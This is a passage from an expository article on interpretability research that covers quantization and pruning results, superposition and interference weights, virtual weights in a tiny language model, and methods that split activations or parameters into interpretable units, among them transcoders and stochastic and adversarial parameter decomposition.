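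### What rounding and pruning show

Developers routinely round weights to save memory. A weight usually takes 16 bits, and storing it in 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, typically with a separate scale for each small block of weights. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) compares five methods of 4-bit rounding. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 63.1% on seven question-answering tests with 16-bit weights and between 61.4% and 62.1% with 4-bit weights. The 1B model's average fell slightly more, from 57.2% to between 54.5% and 55.6%.

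Accuracy falls quickly below 4 bits per weight. In *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), MobileLLM-1B averages 61.2% at 4 bits, 55.5% at 3 bits and 41.6% at 2 bits. Researchers disagree about how much very low precision must harm a model, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to different ways of testing. The rounding method also matters. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B fell from 95.3% to 92.1% at 4 bits but to 65.1% at 8 bits. The larger drop at 8 bits probably reflects a flaw in the 8-bit scheme.

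Pruning, which sets weights to zero, is a harsher test. LeCun and colleagues published its basic formula in 1989. Near the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so removing a weight w raises the loss by about ½hw², where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Removing a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.000125. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates h from running averages that Adam already keeps, gradually removes the weights whose removal would raise the loss least, and continues training the rest. SparseGPT, an older method, removes weights in a single pass and adjusts the others layer by layer. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B, which is 5.47 before pruning.

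| Weights set to zero | SparseGPT, single pass | Jang and colleagues, with continued training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 13.48 |
| 99% | failed | 19.67 |

With continued training, the model does better on 1% of its weights than it does on 30% after a single pruning pass without retraining. The small weights did matter together, since zeroing the smallest 70% in one step raised perplexity to about 44,000. Further training of the remaining weights brought it down to 7.72, so they could largely compensate for the removal. A much smaller set of values can therefore do a similar job after retraining, even though the present network relies heavily on the values it has.

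Without retraining, far fewer weights can be removed before performance drops sharply. *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) reports that the average score of Llama2-7B-chat dropped by 0.68% when a fifth of its weights were set to zero, by 11.10% with half and by 43.44% with 70%. Larger models lose less accuracy. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing half of Qwen3-32B lowered its average accuracy from 72.12% to 66.48%, while the same cut lowered Qwen3-4B's from 65.38% to 47.63%.

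Super weights are a major exception to this. Subramanian and colleagues raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B from 9.59 to 42,024 by zeroing a handful of them. Most weights hardly matter individually, but this can't be assumed of a particular weight without testing it.

### Similar loss, different behaviour

Moving the weights along a flat direction of the average loss can still change the loss on individual tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the altered models beat the original on a given task, and their share grew with model size. But the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and part of the gains came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on school mathematics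 problems, keeping the best 20 of 300 altered versions of each model. On new problems, an average of only about a fifth of those 20 still beat the original, and six of the 18 models had none that did. Many of the apparent improvements were therefore luck, but some networks with weights near those of a trained network clearly behave differently from it.

Separate training runs produce larger differences. For *Model Zoos* (2022), Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, but the average cosine distance between the networks' weights was 0.77, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. Some of that distance could come from similar neurons appearing in a different order, because the comparison used the raw weights.

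*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) corrects for this in transformers up to the size of Pythia-70m by searching for the best reordering of neurons and heads, the best scaling of each neuron and the best rotations. The activations of networks trained from different seeds then match, apart from a rotation of the residual stream. The parameters still differ, because each layer can produce the same outputs with several different parameter settings. If this holds for larger models, which nobody has shown, a description of one network's activations could apply to another network trained on the same data, but the individual weights would have to be explained separately for each network.

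## Why one weight serves many features at once

Separate training runs give a network different weights, and even within one network a single weight usually affects how the network handles several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog".

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which leaves out useful ones that nobody has discovered yet. They tentatively preferred the third, which defines features as the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

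Most neurons in large language models seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose two features have strengths a and b, and one neuron computes a + b while another computes a − b (ignoring the ReLU). Both neurons respond to both features, but a later layer can recover a exactly as half the sum of the two outputs and b as half their difference. The features' directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, treat this as a rotated version of a code with one neuron per feature. They count features as superposed only if their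 directions overlap and some procedure can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. They also cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can appear even in networks with room for every feature, because random starting weights may place several features on one neuron and training may leave them there.

Superposition also differs from what neuroscientists call a distributed representation, which spreads information about one thing over several neurons. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains the difference using coloured shapes. Here are three ways to represent four colours and four shapes, which make 16 possible objects:

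| Code | Neurons | Response to a red circle |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per coloured shape | 16 | One neuron is active |
| One neuron per colour and one per shape | 8 | "Red" and "circle" are active |
| A different on-off pattern for each object | 4 | Some pattern of the four neurons |

The eight-neuron code is distributed, but each neuron has one meaning. Olah calls this composition. The four-neuron code is an extreme case of superposition. It uses the fewest neurons, but a later neuron can't usually pick out all the red objects with a weighted sum, and the code has no general way to represent two objects at once. Unlike composition, which lets features combine freely, superposition relies on most combinations never occurring. A network can use both if features are sparse, meaning that each input contains only a few of the many possible features.

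### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are enough to show how superposition works:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For features 1 and 2 it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other pairs give the same value. The network stores an input as the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. At strength 1, this gives:

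| Features present | Stored vector | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature is recovered exactly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it, while two features are each recovered at half strength. Three equally strong features cancel out, so no procedure could distinguish them from an empty input.

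The arrangement is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each of three features is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, 99% of the inputs that contain any of them contain just one. If each is present on half of the inputs, the share is only 43%.

The ReLU is also essential in an even smaller case that Shi and colleagues work through, where a single dimension stores two on-off features. One feature adds 1 to the stored number and the other subtracts 1. With a ReLU for each sign, the network makes a mistake only when both features are present. If each feature occurs 1% of the time, the expected squared error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 if the network stores only one feature. But no linear function of the stored number can explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. Researchers who use a linear function to test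 for a feature could therefore wrongly conclude that the network does not represent it.

We can now see what happens to a single weight. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weight u on the first dimension and weight v on the second. Its response to each feature is

- feature 1: u
- feature 2: −0.5u + 0.87v
- feature 3: −0.5u − 0.87v

Raising u changes the neuron's response to all three features. The three responses always add up to zero because the three directions do, so training can't adjust the response to one feature without changing at least one of the others.

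### When training produces superposition

Earlier researchers had speculated about superposition, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration in a neural network before their own. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features, x, into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of biases. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

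Without the ReLU, this loss is roughly a sum of two parts. With equally important features, it is

Σ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features, in both orders. The first part is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. Leaving out one of three features costs 1. The triangle leaves none out, but its six overlaps of −0.5 cost 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so superposition is not worthwhile. With the ReLU and only one feature present at a time, the negative overlaps cost nothing and the triangle is better.

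The trained networks behaved accordingly. With five features of varying importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, which a ReLU alone doesn't correct, so training made the biases slightly negative to cut off small false outputs.

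When features were independent and equally important, training arranged their directions into triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, which Elhage and colleagues suspected were partly peculiar to their toy model. Features that often occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, and features that never did tended to get opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues also suggested that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron, but they left open how far their results apply to real networks.

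### How many features a layer can hold and compute

A layer can store a huge number of features if few are present at once. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d in d dimensions. If ten features of strength 1 are present and the total interference must stay below 0.1, keeping every overlap below 0.01 is enough, which takes on the order of 10,000 dimensions. With 20 features present, the limit on each overlap halves and the layer needs about four times as many dimensions.

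*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that no choice of directions avoids this nearly quadratic growth if a weighted sum must be able to read every feature. A procedure that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the stored vector needs only about twice the dimensions for twice as many features active at once. The total number of stored features matters much less, because the required width grows only with its logarithm. A layer of d neurons could therefore store a number of features exponential in d.

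Computing new features takes a much larger network than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied tasks such as computing many logical ANDs in parallel, where each AND is true if two particular input features are both present. They used a counting argument to find a lower bound on the number of parameters needed. Suppose a network must output 1,000 yes-or-no features in a rearranged order. There are 1,000! possible orders, and only the parameters can determine which one the network produces. Specifying one order takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits, so a network with 4-bit parameters needs more than 2,100 of them.

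In general, computing m features of this kind takes at least on the order of m log m bits of parameters. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons, this is roughly ten million, up to a constant factor. Adler and Shavit designed networks that nearly reach this limit, and concluded that the number of parameters is a good estimate of the number of features a network computes. However, their proof covers architectures that must be able to perform any task in a large family, while a trained network has to perform only one.

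Other constructions are less efficient. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes one that handles about d^1.5 features in d dimensions, or about a million in 10,000 dimensions. Details such as the bias can also matter a great deal. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), the bias alone can decide whether an idealised layer that detects ANDs tolerates m features or only the fourth root of m, which is 100 when m is 100 million.

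It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques later turned up in small, ordinarily trained networks. But according to *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy network that learned to compute the ANDs of all pairs of features used dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones in the proofs. Bhagat and colleagues argued in 2025 that another toy network probably did not compute in superposition, though it seemed to. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that networks trained to minimise the fourth power of their errors probably do.

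### Interference weights

When features share dimensions, the connections between them do too. In the triangle example, one matrix writes three features into two dimensions and another reads them out. Multiplying the two matrices gives the effective connection from every feature to every feature, which researchers call a virtual weight:

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
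| From 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If the network's task is to copy each feature, only the three weights equal to 1 are useful. The other six are interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful and exist only because the features share dimensions.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained two copies of such a network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, from different random starting values. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a network with a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. They suggested that interference may be the main obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general instead of on one input at a time,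 but called these results very preliminary.

A shared weight may not be the sum of separate contributions, though researchers often assume it is. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the network must double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. If the weight were the sum of a separate 2 for each feature, it would be 4.

### Reading a one-layer language model

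The first clear example of an interference weight in a trained transformer comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a model with about 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. It has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP with 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

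Because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, the researchers replaced the MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder, a layer trained to imitate the MLP using features that are rarely active. They added the transcoder's error back as a separate correction, which kept the outputs identical to the original model's.

They then multiplied the matrices along every route between the model's inputs, features and outputs. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, and the outputs are the scores for the next token.

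| Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output score | 21 million |
| Input to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to output score | 17 million |
| Input to input, setting how much attention one pays to another | 105 million |
| Input through attention to output score | 84 million |
| Input through attention to feature | 84 million |

These connections total about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters, so they cannot all vary independently. For example, 256 parameters determine the vector for the token "IN", and each of them affects the virtual weights from "IN" to all 4,096 output scores.

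To find out which virtual weights matter, Turner and colleagues used two measures. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w from a token to an output score, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the model gives to the output in question. Suppose that w is 2 and that the token makes up one in a thousand tokens of text. If the model gives the output a probability of 0.3 whenever the token is present, the effectiveness is 0.00042. If the probability is 0.00001, the effectiveness is 0.00000002, about 21,000 times smaller, although the weight is the same.

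A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For example, a weight of 1 might raise the score of an output with a probability of 0.2. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86 where that output is correct and lowers it by 0.14 where the output is wrong, so the weight is helpful overall if the output is correct more than about 14% of the time.

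The researchers illustrate this with the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the titles of some scientific papers. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output score raises the score of "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. It has little effect because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions", and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the top entries were all plausible capitalised endings.

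The model predicts "E" because "E" scores fairly well on all three main routes to the output (directly from the input, through attention and through the MLP). But the highest-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct route, "ely" through attention and "ATION" through the MLP.

Large virtual weights can be informative or misleading, and telling which requires data as well as the weights. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones point to pieces of Chinese characters and are very helpful. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, they point to Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. A feature that responds to new lines in code appears from its weights to depend mainly on a token's position in the text, but a second route through attention almost exactly cancels the position's direct effect.

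Effectiveness separates helpful from harmful weights only at the top of its range. Among 1,111 virtual weights that the researchers sampled, the most effective were all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 on new text, compared with 8.32 for a model that gives every token the same probability.

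| Virtual weights removed | Left in place | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most of the virtual weights are therefore unnecessary, but removing 85% of them still leaves about 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. Removing 99%, which brings the number close to the original 2.9 million, damaged the model badly.

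A better way of choosing which weights to remove would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, or about 158 million in the whole model. Some may have appeared helpful by chance, but the clearly helpful ones still made up tens of percent of the sample. Most of the helpful weights contribute very little. The most helpful 2.4% of the sample account for an estimated 90% of its total helpfulness, but 2.4% of the whole model is still 8 million weights, almost three times the number of original parameters. This estimate adds up the effects of removing one weight at a time, so it ignores joint effects.

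Multiplying out the weights gives connections between units that are easier to interpret, but it produces more useful connections than there were original parameters. The method also requires a lot of computation. Olah and colleagues were already training transcoders with tens of millions of features for larger models, and 10 million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections.

### Would better features shrink the count?

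Turner and colleagues suspect that the count is so high because they chose the wrong units. If each of 1,000 tokens that end a word raises the scores of 1,000 tokens that begin one, describing this takes a million virtual weights between tokens. Adding a feature for "the last word is complete" would reduce the description to 1,000 connections into the feature and 1,000 out of it, just as two short lists can describe a large matrix of rank 1.

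Nobody has found a set of features that makes the connections simple across the whole model. The transcoder could be better, because some of its features are polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. Training a transformer to keep most of its weights at zero also gives simpler connections, but the model performs somewhat worse. A model may use tens of millions of separate connections that no choice of features can summarise, and the experiment can't rule this out.

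### Are features directions at all?

All of this assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Good evidence supports it in some cases. Researchers have found single directions that predict the sentiment of a text or whether a model will refuse a request, and moving the activations along them changes the model's behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the strong version, in which all features are separate directions that work the same way everywhere, is almost certainly false for language models.

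The main objection to treating features as directions is that some seem to form curves or surfaces. For example, the vectors for the days of the year often form a circle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models represent beliefs about a numerical distribution on a curved surface, so no single direction describes those beliefs everywhere. A set of directions, each applying to a small region, worked very well.

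*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends the view that features are directions by showing that curved structures can come from ordinary features that tend to be active together. Its examples rebuild these structures from small groups of features, using only how active each feature is, not its direction. The groups came from exploratory searching, so they don't show how often this happens.

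The number of virtual weights depends on what counts as one feature. Suppose a network places the twelve months on a circle. If each month is a feature, the months have twelve virtual weights to any one output score. But all twelve directions lie in the same plane, so two numbers determine all twelve weights. Treating "month" as one two-dimensional feature would leave only those two numbers to explain.

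The weight from "IN" to "utions" does not depend on this debate, because it connects an input token directly to an output score and nobody had to identify any features to find it.

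## Replacing single weights with larger units of explanation

Turner and colleagues needed 331 million connections to describe a model with 2.9 million parameters, and they suspected that they had chosen the wrong units. Researchers have proposed replacing single weights and neurons with either directions in the activations or pieces of the weights. The pieces add up to the whole network, and any one input should need only a few of them.

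### Units in the activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It turns a vector of activations x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x′ = Dz

Researchers call the entries of z latents, and each latent has its own direction, a column of the matrix D. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the latents, and this penalty keeps most of them at zero on any given input. If the model stores its features in superposition, the latents should come to match the features. For example, an autoencoder with three latents could find the three directions in the triangle example, although the activations there have only two dimensions. To interpret a latent, researchers read the texts on which it is most active.

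To see how much an autoencoder misses, researchers replace the activations x with its reconstruction x′, run the rest of the model and measure the loss. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues convert this loss into the share of the model's training computation needed to reach it. They cite an autoencoder with 16 million latents for a single layer of GPT-4. When its output replaces the real activations, GPT-4 does about as well as it did after 10% of its training. The 10% figure makes the increase in loss seem larger than it is, because loss falls slowly late in training. In the paper's own small model, the loss was 2.94 after about 12% of training and 2.71 at the end.

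An autoencoder describes what a network represents at one point, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder, such as the one Turner and colleagues substituted for an MLP, partly fills this gap because it has the same form as an autoencoder but predicts the layer's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

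Researchers can use units like these to draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the active units, and its arrows show how much each unit contributed to later units and to the score of the next token. An arrow's strength is the gradient of the later unit with respect to the earlier one, multiplied by the earlier unit's activation. If a unit for "princess" has an activation of 4, and raising it by 1 would raise a unit for "female" by 0.5, the arrow between them has strength 2. Researchers usually block every route through a third unit, so that the arrow measures only the direct effect.

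Gradients can badly underestimate an influence. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, slightly strengthening the match with that token barely changes the head's output, so the gradient is close to zero. But removing the match altogether would change the output completely. An attribution graph also applies only to the prompt it was built for, and nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone.

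### Feature splitting and other faults

A larger dictionary of latents often breaks one useful unit into several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. For example, a layer might copy two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Two units are enough to describe it, but most inputs activate both. A dictionary could instead have a separate unit for every ten degrees of direction of the vector (x₁, x₂). Only one unit would then be active on each input, and the error would be at most about 9% of the vector's length. Training rewards having few active units, so it may well produce the second solution, although the layer contains no mechanism that distinguishes between directions. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have one latent for every training example and act as a lookup table.

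Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on the same model. The number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, and a geometric check confirmed that the larger dictionaries split features that the smaller ones already had.

A related fault is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases that belong to a general one. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might fail to respond to "snake" because a latent for snakes already covers it.

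A transcoder also computes its result differently from the layer it replaces. It is much wider, so it can carry out computations that the original layer could not, and closely matching outputs don't prove that the two work the same way. For example, a network that places the months on a circle could move from one month to the next by rotating the circle by 30 degrees, which takes a single matrix of rank 2. A transcoder would probably learn a separate unit for each month, which could give accurate predictions but wouldn't reveal that the network uses a rotation. Nobody has found an equally satisfactory way to break attention layers into activation units.

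### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition avoids replacing the network. It writes the weights as a sum of simpler pieces and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few of the pieces. The triangle example shows what such pieces look like. The matrix that writes the three features into two dimensions is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
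| Dimension 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

We can write the matrix as the sum of three rank-1 matrices, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is present, the pieces for features 2 and 3 output zero, so removing them changes nothing. Splitting the matrix by rows would take only two pieces, but features 2 and 3 would each need both. Using more pieces than the rank of the matrix therefore gives a simpler account of each input.

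The matrix that reads the features back is more complicated. When only feature 1 is present, the pieces that read features 2 and 3 each output −0.5. Removing them is harmless only because the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero anyway. So whether a piece matters on a given input also depends on the rest of the network.

The first method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from 2025. Each of its components has a value for every parameter in the network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how important each component is, adds up the k most important ones, and trains this sum to give the same output as the original network. Further loss terms make all the components add up to the original parameters and keep each component's matrices close to low rank.

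In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey list three weaknesses of APD. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so splitting a network of 28 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing 280 billion numbers. The user has to choose k in advance without knowing how many mechanisms a typical input needs, and on toy models the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. APD also uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and these estimates are often poor.

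Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces called subcomponents. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. Researchers can later group subcomponents that are active together into full components.

Instead of using k and the gradients, SPD trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance on each input, a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays whole, one with g = 0.3 keeps between 30% and 100% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can lose any amount. Another penalty pushes every g towards zero. The predictors therefore learn to give a low g to as many subcomponents as can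 be removed without changing the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including the toy models from earlier tests of APD. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of them, and also in two harder networks that APD could hardly handle.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to transformers. The first test used a two-layer model with one attention head per layer. Each input contains a marker token at a random position and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first marker. It can do this in two steps. The token after the first marker attends to the marker and records that it follows one, and the final marker then attends to that token and copies it. The decomposition found both steps. Five of the six decomposed matrices needed only one subcomponent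 each, while the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to copy, needed eleven.

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers, using only two sentences: one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and one saying that Tiger Woods plays golf. Together the sentences used 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active on parts of Bryant's name and one on "Woods". Suppressing the subcomponents for one athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other sentence. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed only the link from athlete to sport. But a decomposition based on two sentences can't show what these subcomponents do in other texts, and Christensen and Smith say their evaluation was qualitative and limited to particular tasks.

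### Why VPD uses an adversary

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in April 2026. They look for components that meet four requirements, which training encourages through a combination of five penalties. Each component must also be built from rank-1 subcomponents, which limits its complexity.

| Requirement | What it means | Penalty during training |
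|---|---|---|
| Parameter-faithful | The components add up to the network's parameters | The size of whatever the components leave out |
| Minimal | Each input needs as few components as possible | The sum of the causal importances |
| Mechanistically faithful | Any selection that includes the important components gives the right output | The change in output after random ablations, and the change after adversarial ones |
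| Simple | Each component does as little as possible | An extra cost for subcomponents that matter on many tokens |

VPD stores whatever the subcomponents leave out in a leftover matrix, so the subcomponents and the leftover always add up exactly to the original weights. It treats the leftover as unimportant on every input, which forces the subcomponents to account for the network's behavior.

The extra penalty on frequently used subcomponents discourages merging unrelated mechanisms. Two mechanisms that never act on the same input can sometimes fit into a single rank-1 matrix, and the importance penalty alone would not discourage this. Under the extra penalty, one subcomponent that matters fully on 2,000 tokens is penalized about 10% more than two that matter fully on 1,000 tokens each, combined, so training favors keeping the mechanisms separate.

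Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest requirement. It demands that every selection works in order to rule out unfaithful decompositions. For the matrix that copies x₁ and x₂, a faithful decomposition has one piece for each number. An unfaithful one could have four pieces, which copy the part of the input that lies along lines at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Together these pieces copy the input twice, so the leftover subtracts one copy. For the input (1, 0), only the piece at 0 degrees counts as important in the unfaithful decomposition.

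| Pieces switched on | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| The one at 0 degrees | (1, 0) |
| All four and the leftover | (1, 0) |
| The ones at 0 and 45 degrees | (1.5, 0.5) |
| All four without the leftover | (2, 0) |

The misleading decomposition passes if we test only with all the unimportant pieces on or all of them off, but it fails for selections in between. If we accepted it, the input (1, 1) would appear to need one piece instead of two. This is the same problem as feature splitting, but in the weights, and testing every selection rules it out.

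The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains one input and another set explains a second, switching on both sets should still give the right output for both inputs. Without this property, explanations of single inputs might never combine into an explanation of the whole network.

Nobody can test every selection, because even 100 pieces that are either on or off allow about 10³⁰ of them. SPD tests random selections, which can miss serious failures. Suppose 50 supposedly unimportant pieces each raise a score by 1 and another 50 each lower it by 1. The net effect is zero when all of them are on or all are off. Multiplying each by a random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the score by about 3, but keeping the first 50 and removing the rest shifts it by 50. VPD searches for such selections with gradient ascent, which adjusts the multipliers step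 by step in whichever direction changes the network's output most, and its training then penalises the damage they cause.

### What VPD found in a small language model

The researchers had trained their four-layer transformer on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 28 million of its 67 million parameters lie outside the matrix that stores the token vectors, and VPD decomposed all 24 matrices that contain them. It could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used 9,972. On average, 205 were important at each position in a text.

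Subcomponents shorten the description of how the network processes each token, but not the description of the whole network. A subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so all 9,972 together take between 15 and 38 million, about as many as the weights they replace. The 205 that matter for one token take at most 0.8 million, under 3% of the number of weights.

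The reconstruction is good when everything is on and worse when only the important subcomponents remain.

| What the model keeps | Loss | Share of training that would give this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents after random ablation | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
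| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These figures for a whole model compare well with the 10% for one layer of GPT-4, though the comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

VPD is much less robust against its adversary, which searches for harmful ablations. After 20 search steps, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. It reached 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most 10.8, so ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents makes the predictions far worse than those of such a model.

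The researchers argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. A long enough search can find rare combinations in which the interference from many unused circuits adds up, and requiring an explanation to withstand all of them would rule out explanations that are right for practical purposes. But the researchers don't yet have a good answer for how much robustness an explanation needs, and they suspect that a better decomposition could be much more robust than theirs.

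### Comparison with transcoders

Replacing all four MLP layers with transcoders raised the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active units. This was true for counts of units per matrix, units per MLP and parameters in the active units. But VPD is trained for the final output, while standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's activations. When both had the same training objective, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, though it was still more robust when tested on a different objective from the one used in training.

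They also tested how coherent the units are. A language model saw several texts that activate a unit and one that does not, and had to pick the odd one out, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained in the standard way and better than transcoders trained on the final output. The researchers had first discarded every use of a subcomponent with an importance below 0.1, which greatly improved VPD's score.

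VPD and transcoders differ most clearly in feature splitting. The researchers ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use kept growing with the dictionary. (Here a subcomponent counted as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens, a different rule from the one behind the figure of 9,972.) This stable count is some evidence that the units belong to the network, but it doesn't prove that the decomposition is the only valid one.

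### Attention spread across heads

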